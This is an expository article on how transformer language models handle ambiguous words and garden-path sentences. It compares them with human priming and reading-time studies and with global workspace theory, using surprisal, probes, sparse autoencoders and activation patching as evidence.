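# How language models handle rival readings of ambiguous words and sentences

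## What it means to hold two readings at once

A word, phrase or sentence is ambiguous when it allows more than one interpretation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by computing how likely each possible next word of a text is. They constantly process ambiguous text, often before reaching the words that would resolve it. In the meantime, a model's internal processing might settle on one interpretation immediately, keep several active, or do something else. To find out which of these happens, researchers have used test sentences from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language. The answer also bears on global workspace theory, a theory of conscious access that includes predictions about the interpretations that aren't selected.

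A *reading* is one complete interpretation of an ambiguous word, phrase or sentence. The *losing reading* is the one that context or later words rule out or make unlikely. In "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm", the girl seems at first to be attacking the lamb. But "remained" needs a subject, which can only be "the lamb", so the girl attacked someone or something the sentence doesn't mention, and the lamb stayed calm. The word "bank" is ambiguous in a different way: it can mean the edge of a river or a firm that looks after money, and "She walked to the bank" fits either. In "Anna told Maria that she had won", the grammar and the word meanings are clear, but "she" could be Anna or Maria.

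### Three garden paths

Psycholinguists call the lamb sentence a *garden-path sentence*, after the idiom for misleading someone. Its opening favours one *parse*, a reading at the level of grammar that fixes which words depend on which. A later *disambiguating word* (here "remained") rules that parse out. Three types dominate the experiments on language models, and Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, illustrate all of them with the same girl and the same lamb:

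| Type | Ambiguous sentence | Unambiguous control |
|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained calm | The girl found that the lamb remained calm |
| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm |

The first half of each label names the parse that the opening favours, and the second half names the correct one. In NP/Z, "attacked" seems to take a noun phrase (NP) as its object but takes nothing, a "zero" complement (Z). The comma in the control ends the clause before the next noun phrase can be misread as the object. In NP/S, "found" seems to have a noun phrase as its object, as if the girl had come across a lamb, but it is followed by a whole sentence (S) about what the lamb did. The word "that" marks the start of this sentence.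 MV/RR is the hardest to see. "Fed" looks like the main verb (MV), with the girl giving the lamb its food, but it belongs to a reduced relative clause (RR), one that has lost its "who was". The sentence means that somebody served the girl lamb and she remained calm.

Both versions of each sentence contain the same disambiguating word, so a comparison at "remained" separates the effect of the ambiguity from the effect of the word itself. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, instead build their controls by swapping the verb. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill may or may not be the object of the verb. With "rejected" in place of "signed" it has to be the object, and with "arrived" it cannot be. These controls provide an unambiguous example of each parse, which helps researchers recognise both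 inside a model. Hanna and Mueller also cite earlier work in which both people and models had less trouble with NP/S sentences than with NP/Z ones.

### From left to right, and from layer to layer

The models in most of these experiments are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or word pieces, and each token occupies a *position*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which every position starts with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its token. The vector then passes through a stack of processing steps called *layers*. Each layer reads from and adds to a running sum at the position, called the *residual stream*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the transformer as a set of parallel streams, one at each position.

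Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer makes two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

Attn is attention, the only step that moves information between positions. Each of its components assigns weights that sum to one across position $i$ and every earlier position, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". The final position puts about 31% of its weight on the first, 44% on the second and 25% on the third, so its new vector draws on all three. FFN is a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token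 in its vocabulary.

The list inside Attn stops at position $i$, so we know without any experiment that the vectors at a word can't depend on later words. The starting vector at "lamb" depends only on the token "lamb". The vector there after layer 1 depends on the starting vectors from "When" to "lamb", the vector after layer 2 depends on the layer-1 vectors of the same words, and so on through the last layer. If a model reads "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" and then "When the girl attacked the lamb, the dog barked", it computes the same vectors up to and including "lamb" in both, although the girl attacks the lamb only in the second.

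*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) addresses this limitation in vectors used to compare the meanings of whole texts. The opening "She loves summer" produces the same vectors whether the text goes on to complain of the heat or to praise the warm evenings. The paper's solution is to enter the text twice, because positions in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. In a test on Mistral-7B, the second-copy vectors for a shared opening did reflect how the text continued. If the lamb sentence were repeated, the vector for the second "lamb" could reflect "remained", though the vector for the first still could not.

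The restriction does not hold for every language model. *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports that many systems that turn texts into vectors drop it and let attention run in both directions. Masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling gaps, use the words on both sides from the start. Hanna and Mueller leave masked models out because a model that already has the end of the sentence does not model word-by-word processing.

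A left-to-right transformer therefore keeps, by design, any trace of the losing reading that its vectors held at "lamb". A researcher who finds "object of *attacked*" in that vector after the sentence has ended learns nothing new, because the vector was the same before the model processed "remained". The vectors from "remained" onwards are more informative, since they may contain the correct parse, the discarded one or both. Attention at those positions may or may not draw on the old vectors.

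Word order matters for "bank" as well. In "The river burst its bank" the clue comes first, so the vector at "bank" can shift towards the river sense from one layer to the next, and we can ask at which layer that sense becomes dominant. In "The bank was muddy" the clue comes too late to affect the vector at "bank" and can only affect the vectors at "muddy" and later words.

### Predicting both, containing both, using both

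The statement that a model holds two readings at once can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

It may be a claim about output alone: the model's predictions leave room for both readings. The usual measure is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, in bits:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. When "remained" has a much higher surprisal in the ambiguous sentence than in its control, this indicates that the model's predictions had leaned towards the reading that turned out to be wrong.

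Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, had models continue prompts such as "The employees understood the contract" 100 times each and counted how many continuations made "the contract" an object and how many made it a subject. But the probabilities of these continuations don't show what produced them. A table of how often "would" and "very" follow "contract" in English text also leaves room for both continuations, though it contains no parses. For this reason, Hanna and Mueller do not infer from two non-zero probabilities that a model represents two readings.

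A claim about the model's interior is that both readings are *decodable*, meaning that a researcher can recover them from its vectors. One tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that learns to read a property off those vectors, for example whether "the lamb" is the object of "attacked". Its score on examples outside its training set measures how well the vectors predict the property. But Ferrando and colleagues warn that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between vectors and labels, and that some of its success may come from the probe learning the task by itself. (One check is to train the same probe on randomised labels and compare.)

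The other tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a *feature*, and many features respond to one recognisable kind of input. In the small model Pythia-70m, Hanna and Mueller found one feature that responds to subjects of embedded sentences and another that responds mainly to object nouns. If both are active at "song" in "The guitarist knew the song", the vectors there contain some information about both parses.

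Only an intervention can show whether either reading affects the model's output. In *activation patching*, researchers copy an internal vector from one run of a model into another, let the remaining computation proceed, and measure how the output changes. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching one component changes a prediction from "Italy" to "France". For a garden-path sentence, the copied vector could come from a control sentence that allows only one parse. Researchers can also set single features to zero or to a high value. To show that *both* readings affect the output, they must alter each one in the same sentence and find that the output shifts each time. Finding no effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for an alteration. Some positive effects are also doubtful, because an artificial value can push a vector outside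 the range that occurs in ordinary use.

### Serial, parallel, or neither

Psycholinguists have argued for decades over whether people hold two readings at once. In *Distinguishing Serial and Parallel Parsing*, Gibson and Pearlmutter (2000) describe a *serial* parser as one that keeps at most one structure at any moment, and a *parallel* parser as one that keeps more than one at least some of the time. After a wrong choice, a serial parser has to reanalyse the sentence, whereas a parallel parser can switch to a structure it already has.

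The dispute has lasted because serial and parallel parsers can behave so similarly. *Falsifying Serial and Parallel Parsing Models* (Lewis, 2000) describes the overlap. A parser that always kept every structure would never go down a bad garden path, but readers sometimes do, which rules that version out. A parallel parser that ranks its structures and drops the poorest does go down them. If switching to a lower-ranked structure takes effort, this parser also slows down at the disambiguating word, just as a serial parser does when it reanalyses. Slow reading at "remained" is therefore weak evidence for either kind of parser.

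Better evidence comes from the ambiguous stretch itself. Lewis discusses an experiment by Pearlmutter and Mendelsohn with sentences such as "The report that the dictator bombed the country seemed to be false". Relative to unambiguous baselines, people had more trouble with "bombed" than with "described" in the same place. At that point, "that the dictator bombed" could still be a relative clause, which would mean that the dictator bombed a report. That is absurd, whereas describing a report is normal. The absurdity slowed people down, so they had apparently computed the relative-clause reading even though it lost.

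Lewis answered this by supposing that a serial parser varies in its choice, taking the correct structure 60% of the time and the relative clause 40%. The 40% account for both the trouble at "bombed" and the reanalysis later in the sentence. Pooled over many trials, the data show effects of both readings, although nobody had both in mind on any single trial. He concluded that two kinds of model remained viable: serial ones that choose probabilistically and reanalyse, and ranked parallel ones with a reanalysis component added.

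Gibson and Pearlmutter contested parts of his argument and suggested looking at the whole distribution of reaction times at the point of disambiguation. A parser that sometimes guesses wrong could produce a mixture of quick and slow trials there. In *A new argument for co-active parses during language comprehension*, Dillon, Andrews and colleagues (2019) fitted formal models of serial and parallel parsing to people's rapid judgments of whether sentences were acceptable. The results favoured parallel parsing, but Timkey and colleagues still describe the number of parses that people can maintain as poorly understood.

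The same averaging problem arises with language models. Suppose one model gives the two parses equal weight in each of 24 ambiguous sentences, while another settles firmly on the object parse in twelve and the subject parse in the other twelve. The averages are identical, but only the first model holds two readings of a single sentence. Hanna and Mueller report their probe results as means over sentences, so those results can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Their feature counts are somewhat more informative. More than half of the features for each parse were active. If that figure is a mean over sentences, some sentences must have activated features for both parses, because the two means could not both exceed one half if every sentence activated features for only one parse.

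Transformers are easier to study than human readers in one respect, because the same text always produces the same vectors, apart from rounding. Chance enters only when the system draws the next word. The model's parse of a prompt therefore doesn't change from one run to the next, and a researcher can examine a single sentence without pooling trials. When Aina and Linzen draw 100 continuations of one prompt and find both parses among them, all 100 start from the same vectors for that prompt.

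Lewis also mentions in a footnote that parsing might be neither serial nor parallel if a parser can leave part of the structure unspecified. A transformer's vector at "lamb" could likewise represent a noun phrase whose role is still open, rather than two rival parses. A probe that has to choose between the parses might return near-even odds for such a vector, as it might for one that carries both. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to find features specific to each parse that are active together in one sentence, and show that removing either one affects the output.

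## Ambiguous words in human listeners and the predictions of workspace theory

People who hear an ambiguous word in a sentence usually notice only one of its meanings, so psycholinguists measure *priming* instead of asking them whether they had both in mind. Priming occurs when a word speeds up people's responses to related words that follow it. The response is usually a *lexical decision*, in which a person presses one button if a string of letters is a word and another if it isn't. For example, "bugs" can mean insects or hidden microphones. If people recognise "spy" faster than an unrelated word just after hearing "bugs", the microphone meaning was probably active, even if they noticed only the insect meaning.

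### Both meanings, for a moment

In 1976, David Swinney and David Hakes published evidence that context could completely prevent listeners from activating the second meaning of an ambiguous word. Their listeners pressed a button when they heard a word that began with a given sound, such as the /k/ of "corner". An ambiguous word shortly before it slowed their response, but not when the sentence had already made the meaning clear, as in "he found several spiders, roaches, and other bugs in the corner of his room". According to a blog summary, *Swinney* (2013), Swinney later doubted this result because the response may have come too late, after the second meaning had been activated and had faded.

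Swinney (1979) therefore played people the sentence and showed them letter strings on a screen at chosen moments. At the end of "bugs", people recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than an unrelated word such as "sew", although the sentence was plainly about insects. A few syllables later, they were faster only for "ant". Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, put the delay at four syllables, though the blog summary gives three.

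Tanenhaus, Leiman and Seidenberg (1979) found a similar pattern when grammar settled the meaning. "Rose" can be a flower or the past tense of "rise", and most sentences allow only one of these. Both meanings produced priming at first, but after 200 milliseconds only the fitting one did. They also tested words with two noun meanings in sentences that favoured neither, such as "John removed the organ". Both meanings again produced priming immediately. After 200 milliseconds there was priming on about half the trials, as there would be if each listener had kept one meaning and dropped the other. But weaker activation of both meanings might look similar in averaged response times.

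The immediate effect could also have come from averaging across listeners. Hogaboam and Perfetti (1975) proposed that people try the meanings one at a time, starting with the most common, and stop when one fits. Most experiments had used words whose two meanings were about equally common. If half the listeners tried the insect meaning first and the other half tried the microphone meaning, the pooled data could show priming for both, even though many listeners had reached only one. Lewis's defence of serial parsing relies on the same argument about averaging.

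Onifer and Swinney tested this proposal with words that have one common and one rare meaning. They asked 25 students for the first meaning that came to mind for each word, and chose 16 words for which the common meaning averaged 89% of the answers and the rare one 11%. The critical sentences supported the common meaning, so a search that stops at the first fitting meaning should never reach the rare one. But listeners still responded faster to words related to the rare meaning immediately after the ambiguous word, which is good evidence against the one-at-a-time search. By 1.5 seconds, only the meaning that fitted the sentence produced priming.

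### Limits from context and frequency

Other experiments found no sign of the second meaning. Schvaneveldt and Meyer (1976) showed people three written words in a row. After "save", "bank" sped up the response to "money", but after "river" it did not. Hogaboam and Perfetti had people judge whether the last word of a sentence was ambiguous, and people were faster when the sentence required the rarer meaning. This makes sense if people always think of the common meaning but don't think of the rare one when the common one fits. Onifer and Swinney replied that people make this judgment late, after one meaning has become conscious, and that these listeners always knew which word to examine. They also listed several failed attempts to show that people access more than one meaning.

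Timing accounts for part of the disagreement. Rohaut, Alario and colleagues (2016), in *Unconscious semantic processing of polysemous words is not automatic*, point out that earlier experiments with less than 300 milliseconds between the ambiguous word and the target had found several active meanings. Experiments with longer gaps could easily miss a second meaning that was active only briefly. They still leave open which of four kinds of model is right: context decides which meaning people access, frequency sets the order, all meanings become active every time, or some mixture of these. The immediate priming in Swinney's sentences rules out the strictest version of the context model, in which a fitting context always blocks the other meaning.

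### Ambiguous words that nobody noticed

Marcel (1980) asked whether people need to be aware of an ambiguous word to select one of its meanings. Participants saw three words in sequence and made a lexical decision on the last. In "hand", "palm", "wrist", the first and last words fit the same meaning of "palm", while in "tree", "palm", "wrist" they fit different meanings. "Palm" appeared either for 500 milliseconds or for 10 milliseconds with a *mask*, a visual pattern meant to stop people noticing the word. Only the meaning that fitted the first word produced priming when "palm" was visible, but both meanings did when it was masked. Marcel concluded that people unconsciously access every meaning, with no limit on capacity, and that context only decides which one becomes conscious.

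This view lasted more than 35 years, according to Rohaut and Naccache (2018) in *What are the boundaries of unconscious semantic cognition?* The experiment had weaknesses, though. Critics in the 1980s objected that Marcel had not properly checked whether people could see the masked words. His targets also appeared 610 or 1,510 milliseconds after the masked word, but most masked priming disappears within a few hundred milliseconds.

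Rohaut and colleagues repeated the design with stricter checks on visibility and much shorter gaps. In their first experiment, with 32 French speakers, masked words produced no priming. Visible words gave Marcel's pattern in participants who saw them in the first half of the session, but both meanings produced priming in those who saw them in the second half. Fatigue may have weakened the selection of one meaning or led participants to stop using the context word.

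The second experiment had 48 participants and a gap of 100 milliseconds for masked words. When words were visible, the meaning that fitted the context sped up responses by 14 milliseconds compared with a control, and the other meaning had no effect. Masked words had an effect only in participants who pressed the "word" button with their right hand, and only for the meaning that fitted the context. A third experiment recorded electrical brain activity in 16 people, with masked words only. Response times showed no reliable priming, but the fitting meaning affected brain activity in the first 650 milliseconds after the target appeared. One of several analyses also found a weaker effect of the other meaning in that period. Both effects occurred only when people were told to use their right hand for "word". After 650 milliseconds, both meanings affected brain activity, whichever hand people used.

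These results count against Marcel's conclusion, but they don't firmly establish the opposite. Nobody had predicted the effect of the responding hand. In the third experiment, participants also did slightly better than chance at telling masked words from non-words, so some may have glimpsed them. Rohaut and colleagues suggest that Marcel's participants could see the masked words with some effort, and that the effort distracted them from the context word. If so, both meanings produced priming because there was effectively no context. Marcel's claim of unlimited capacity also conflicts with *Specifying attentional top-down influences on subsequent unconscious semantic processing*, which reports that masked priming depends on how much attention a preceding task has left free.

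If Rohaut and colleagues are right, context can favour one meaning of a word even when people never notice the word. The fact that one meaning wins is then no evidence that it won by becoming conscious. Similarly, if "river" makes a language model settle on the riverside meaning of "bank", this doesn't show that the model has a workspace.

### Baars's argument from ambiguity

Global workspace theory began with Bernard Baars's book *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). Baars compares conscious mental events with similar unconscious ones to find what makes the difference. Ambiguity allows an unusually close comparison because both meanings come from the same word in the same sentence. Both become active, but the listener is aware of only one. Activating a meaning therefore can't be enough to make it conscious.

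In Baars's explanation, many specialised processes work in parallel outside awareness. A message becomes conscious when it enters the *global workspace*, a store of limited capacity whose contents all these processes can use. The processes may produce conflicting interpretations, but the workspace holds only one consistent interpretation at a time, so it can't hold both the insect and the microphone readings. The unselected reading can remain active in the process that produced it, without access to the workspace.

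Priming supports Baars's claim that people activate meanings they never notice. Onifer and Swinney found no priming from the unselected meaning after 1.5 seconds, so priming doesn't show that these meanings stay active. The unselected meaning could still be active, however, in a process that doesn't influence lexical decisions.

### Competition and ignition

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned Baars's idea into a theory about neurons. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on research into a Claude model, summarises the theory. In their account, the workspace is a network of neurons with long connections, spread across the brain but densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal areas. Specialised circuits first process a stimulus on their own. If its representation wins the competition for the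 workspace, the network amplifies it, sustains it and broadcasts it to the rest of the cortex, including the circuits that control speech, so people can report what is in the workspace.

The sudden amplification, called *ignition*, begins about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus and also strengthens activity in the circuits that first extracted the information. A stimulus that fails to ignite the network produces a limited wave of activity that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes ignites the network and sometimes doesn't, so the strength of the response has a bimodal distribution across trials, with many strong responses, many weak ones and few in between.

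A simple curve illustrates this. Let $s$ be the strength of the evidence for a reading, between 0 and 1, and let $a$ be how active the reading becomes:

$$a(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(s - 0.5)}}$$

Raising $s$ from 0.4 to 0.6 takes $a$ from 0.38 to 0.62 when $k = 5$, and from almost 0 to almost 1 when $k = 100$. Suppose small random influences spread $s$ evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 from trial to trial. Then $a$ stays within about 0.12 of one half on the shallow curve, but usually ends up near 0 or 1 on the steep one.

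### What happens to the losing reading

In the neuronal theory, only one reading of "bugs" can occupy the workspace at a time. The theory is less definite about what becomes of the other. Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) distinguish two kinds of unconscious processing. A *subliminal* stimulus is too weak to ignite the workspace, even if the person attends to it. A *preconscious* one is strong enough but doesn't have the person's attention. It stays in a temporary store, and can still become conscious if attention turns to it before it fades. (Marcel also used the word "preconscious", but for a first stage in which all meanings become active.)

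This classification was made for stimuli, such as a faint word or an ignored one, so applying it to a losing reading takes some interpretation. A listener hears "bugs" clearly and is unaware only of one of its meanings. Since the word itself is not weak, preconscious seems the natural category for the losing meaning. The quick disappearance of priming fits the subliminal category better, though a preconscious item also fades if attention never reaches it. The two categories differ in whether attention can still bring the losing reading back, and the priming experiments didn't test this. After finishing a garden-path sentence, people can still believe part of the parse they discarded, which is hard to reconcile with a reading that vanishes within a second. A third possibility, from Baars's version of the theory, is that the losing reading stays active and affects specialised processes without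 ever entering the workspace.

### Layers or positions as time

To test any of this in a language model, researchers have to decide what corresponds to time in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache mention two candidates. One is depth, since a transformer's layers work one after another. The other is the sequence of tokens the model processes, since its own output becomes part of its input when it writes text.

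Swinney's result predicts different things depending on whether layers or positions stand in for time. In the sentence about spiders and roaches, if layers stand in for time, both meanings should be decodable in the early layers at "bugs", and only the insect meaning in the later ones. If positions do, both meanings should stay decodable through the layers at "bugs", and the microphone meaning should be gone by "corner". A model that loses the microphone meaning halfway up the layers at "bugs" fits the first prediction but loses it too soon for the second.

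The early part of the layer version is also too easy to confirm. The starting vector at "bugs" is the same in every sentence, so any information it contains about microphones is there regardless of context. Later layers are more informative because attention may have brought in information from "spiders" and "roaches" by then. In the position version, researchers should look for the microphone meaning in the vectors at "corner", because the vectors at "bugs" do not change once the model has moved past that word.

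Neither choice reproduces ignition completely. In the brain, ignition feeds back to the circuits that first processed the stimulus. While a transformer reads a prompt, nothing computed in a high layer can reach a lower one. Information from a high layer can reach lower layers only when the model writes a token and then processes it. Dehaene and Naccache count the near absence of self-sustaining activity in such models among their main differences from the brain.

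Rohaut and Naccache discuss an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues that leaves the same two explanations open in people. Visible words affected responses to a later target no matter how many words came between. Masked words lost their effect once two or more masked words came between. More intervening words also meant a longer delay, so either the words or the delay could have caused the loss. In a model, researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing layers at one position with the same layer at several positions.

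### Predictions for a language model

The workspace accounts lead to the following predictions. A failed prediction would count against the claim that a language model works as they describe, but would not refute a theory about brains.

| Claim | Prediction for a model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition | As evidence for one reading increases in small steps, early layers follow it smoothly and later layers switch abruptly | Later layers change as smoothly as early ones |
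| Broadcast | The winning reading affects many different tasks, such as defining the word, translating it and drawing inferences | The losing reading affects those tasks just as much, or the winner affects only one |
| Subliminal loser | Its trace shrinks over layers or positions, and a later question about it cannot restore it | The trace keeps its strength, or a question restores it |
| Preconscious loser | Its trace survives for a while without affecting the model's answers, until a question or new clue brings it into use | The trace disappears at once, or survives but no clue can bring it into use |
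| Active loser without access (Baars) | It continues to affect routine predictions of the next word, but not answers about meaning | Removing it changes nothing, or changes the answers as well |

Testing for ignition requires varying the input, since repeating the same text gives the same vectors. Researchers could strengthen the context in small steps, or blend the vectors of two words in varying proportions. They should also check the raw scores of probes that report probabilities, since many of these probes apply a curve like the one above, which can make a smooth change inside the model look like a sudden switch.

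The preconscious prediction is harder to test because a model can go back to the text. Suppose it reads the sentence about spiders and is then asked, "What else could *bugs* mean?" A correct answer doesn't show that the microphone meaning survived, since the model can attend to the vectors at "bugs" again and work out the alternative from there. One check would be to remove any trace of microphones from the positions between "bugs" and the question. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need a trace at those positions.

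## What next-word predictions show about garden-path sentences

The simplest way to study how a language model handles ambiguity is to check whether its next-word probabilities look like those of a parser comparing two parses. Much of this work tests *surprisal theory*, which holds that the time people spend reading a word rises in proportion to its surprisal.

### A word's probability as a weighted sum

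Suppose a parser has a set $S$ of possible parses of the words so far, $w_{1:i}$, and gives each parse $s$ a weight equal to its probability. The probability of the next word, $w_{i+1}$, is then a weighted average of its probabilities under the different parses:

$$P(w_{i+1}\mid w_{1:i}) = \sum_{s\in S} P(w_{i+1}\mid s, w_{1:i})\,P(s\mid w_{1:i})$$

Take "The girl fed the lamb was upset", with some invented numbers. After "lamb", the main-verb parse (the girl gives the lamb its food) has a weight of 0.9, and the reduced-relative parse (somebody serves the girl lamb) has 0.1. "Was" hardly ever follows under the first parse, so its probability there is 0.001. Under the second it is 0.2. The total is

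$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0209$$

which is a surprisal of about 5.6 bits. A parser with only the main-verb parse would give "was" a probability of 0.001, or about 10 bits. In the control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb was upset", only the second parse is possible. If "was" again has a probability of 0.2, its surprisal is 2.3 bits. The *garden-path effect* is the difference between the ambiguous sentence and its control, so here it is 3.3 bits with both parses and 7.6 bits with only the wrong one.

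"Was" also changes the weights. Each parse's new weight is its share of the total, so the main-verb parse falls from 90% to about 4% (0.0009 out of 0.0209) and the other parse rises to about 96%. The table shows what happens if the correct parse starts with a lower weight.

| Weight of the correct parse before "was" | Surprisal of "was" | Weight of the correct parse after "was" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 bits | 96% |
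| 1% | 8.4 bits | 67% |
| 0.1% | 9.7 bits | 17% |
| 0 | 10.0 bits | 0 |

A single word can make a parse with a weight of only 1% the favourite. If a parse has no weight, later words can't raise it, so the parser would have to reanalyse the sentence.

The formula also limits the size of the garden-path effect. If the correct parse has weight $q$, the word's probability in the ambiguous sentence is at least $q$ times its probability in the control, provided the word is equally likely under the correct parse in both. The effect is therefore at most $-\log_2 q$ bits. An effect of 3.3 bits would mean that the correct parse had a weight of at most about 10%, but this inference assumes that the predictions came from a weighted set of parses.

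### Garden-path effects in neural networks

In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) looked for garden-path effects in four models, none of them a transformer. Three were LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes words one at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of them. Their training texts contained about 800 million, 90 million and 1 million tokens. The fourth was a *recurrent neural network grammar*, or RNNG, which predicts a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. It learned from the same million tokens as the third LSTM, but was also given their parses.

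The test of the main-verb/reduced-relative (MV/RR) ambiguity used 29 sentences like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". Leaving out "who was" before "brought" raised the surprisal of "tripped" by 1.9 bits in the largest LSTM, 3.6 bits in the middle one, 0.3 bits in the smallest, and 2.8 bits in the RNNG. If the 3.6 bits came from a weighted set of parses, the correct parse had a weight of no more than about 8%.

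But a high surprisal might have some cause other than a wrong parse. To check, Futrell and colleagues replaced "brought" with "given", which can't be the main verb in "The woman given the sandwich". If the wrong parse caused the whole effect, this change should remove it. The effect shrank in the RNNG and the two larger LSTMs but didn't disappear. Either these models gave some weight to a parse that English grammar forbids, or part of the effect had nothing to do with the choice between parses.

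They ran a similar check on 32 NP/Z sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". Replacing "scratched" with "struggled" means "the vet" can't be the verb's object. This change reliably reduced the garden-path effect only in the two larger LSTMs, so they must have carried some information about the verb across the six words before "took off". The effect did not reliably shrink in the RNNG, which builds explicit parses but was trained on far less text.

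The models also differed from people in how they responded to longer ambiguous stretches. People have more trouble with sentences like "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon in ancient times grew" than with versions in which "grew" comes straight after "the book". The longer stretch made the garden-path effect smaller in the middle and smallest LSTMs, and made no reliable difference in the other two models.

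### Counting parses in sampled continuations

Surprisal at one word gives only an upper limit on the weight of the correct parse. Sampling continuations gives a direct estimate, because the share that follows a parse can serve as that parse's weight. Aina and Linzen sampled continuations from GPT-2 small (a 12-layer transformer) and the middle LSTM from the earlier study, then sorted them with an automatic parser. On 80 of GPT-2's sentences for each type of ambiguity, the parser's labels agreed with a linguist's 99% of the time for NP/S and 95% for NP/Z.

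After NP/S openings such as "The employees understood the contract", 27% of GPT-2's continuations and 19% of the LSTM's made "the contract" the subject of a new clause. After NP/Z openings such as "Even though the band left the party", only 3% of GPT-2's continuations and 4% of the LSTM's made "the party" a subject. A third set of openings contained a word that can be a noun or a verb. For example, "Mary thinks that the pants suit" can continue with "is pretty", which makes "suit" a noun, or "me well", which makes it a verb. On average, about 40% of continuations treated the ambiguous word as a verb.

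The openings behind these averages differed widely. Some NP/S openings led mostly to subject continuations, and the noun/verb openings varied even more. However, many individual NP/S openings produced both kinds of continuation, so the mixed result does not come only from averaging openings that each produced one kind.

The formula limits the garden-path effect to 1.9 bits when the weight is 27% and to 5.1 bits when it is 3%. Openings with more subject continuations should therefore tend to have smaller effects. In the NP/S sentences they did, with a rank correlation of −0.70 for GPT-2 and −0.81 for the LSTM. However, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because both come from the same output probabilities.

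The shares also depend on how a system samples words. Restricting GPT-2 to its more probable words lowered the share of subject continuations from 27% to as little as 22%. Text generated this way makes the model's preference for the object parse look stronger than it is.

Aina and Linzen then added the disambiguating word to each opening. After "The employees understood the contract would", nearly every continuation fitted the subject parse. The same was true of the NP/Z openings, but about 25% of GPT-2's continuations and 8% of the LSTM's wrongly added a second main clause. In "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned", for example, "the tango began" should already be the main clause. When the opening also had a comma after the first verb, the figure was 0.01%.

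A parser that worked exactly as the weighted sum describes should rarely produce these blends. "Began" would shift nearly all the weight from the object parse to the subject parse, and the rest of the sentence would follow the subject parse. GPT-2's predictions after "began" therefore don't match those of a parser that has switched completely from one parse to the other. Aina and Linzen attribute the blends to a lingering effect of the object parse and to difficulty in finding where the first clause ends.

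The models had a different problem with the noun/verb sentences. They often missed agreement cues that came before the ambiguous word, especially when the cues pointed to the verb. For example, "those city hopes" has to be a noun phrase, because "those" is plural and "city" is singular, but one of GPT-2's continuations was "to become wealthier", which treats "hopes" as a verb.

### The gap between surprisal and human reading times

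Garden-path effects in models go in the same direction as those in people but are much too small. *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) measured the human effects in 2,000 people. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word, and the computer recorded the time between presses. The study used 24 sets of matched sentences, including the ones about the girl and the lamb, and 220 to 440 people read each sentence.

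The delay was largest at the word after the disambiguating word, where people were slower than in the control by 202 milliseconds for MV/RR, 150 for NP/Z and 64 for NP/S. The MV/RR delay totaled more than 300 milliseconds over the disambiguating word and the next two words.

Huang and colleagues used the ordinary sentences that people had read in the same sessions to estimate how much reading time each extra bit of surprisal adds, allowing for a word's length, frequency and position. If surprisal accounts for all of the difficulty of garden-path sentences, the same rate should hold for them. Timkey and colleagues simplify the result to about 2 milliseconds per bit for GPT-2. The MV/RR ambiguity adds about 4 bits, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times smaller than the observed delay of about 300 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-millisecond delay would require an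 extra 150 bits, so the words would have to be about $10^{45}$ times less probable than in the control.

The size of the gap depends on the method. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) applied a different statistical model to the same human data. At the word after the disambiguating word, GPT-2 small's surprisal accounted for about 7% of the human delay for MV/RR, 19% for NP/S and 15% for NP/Z. It also predicted the largest delay for NP/Z, whereas people had the most trouble with MV/RR.

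*Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) added a measure of how unexpected a word's grammatical role is. The predicted garden-path effects grew, but they were still far smaller than the human ones.

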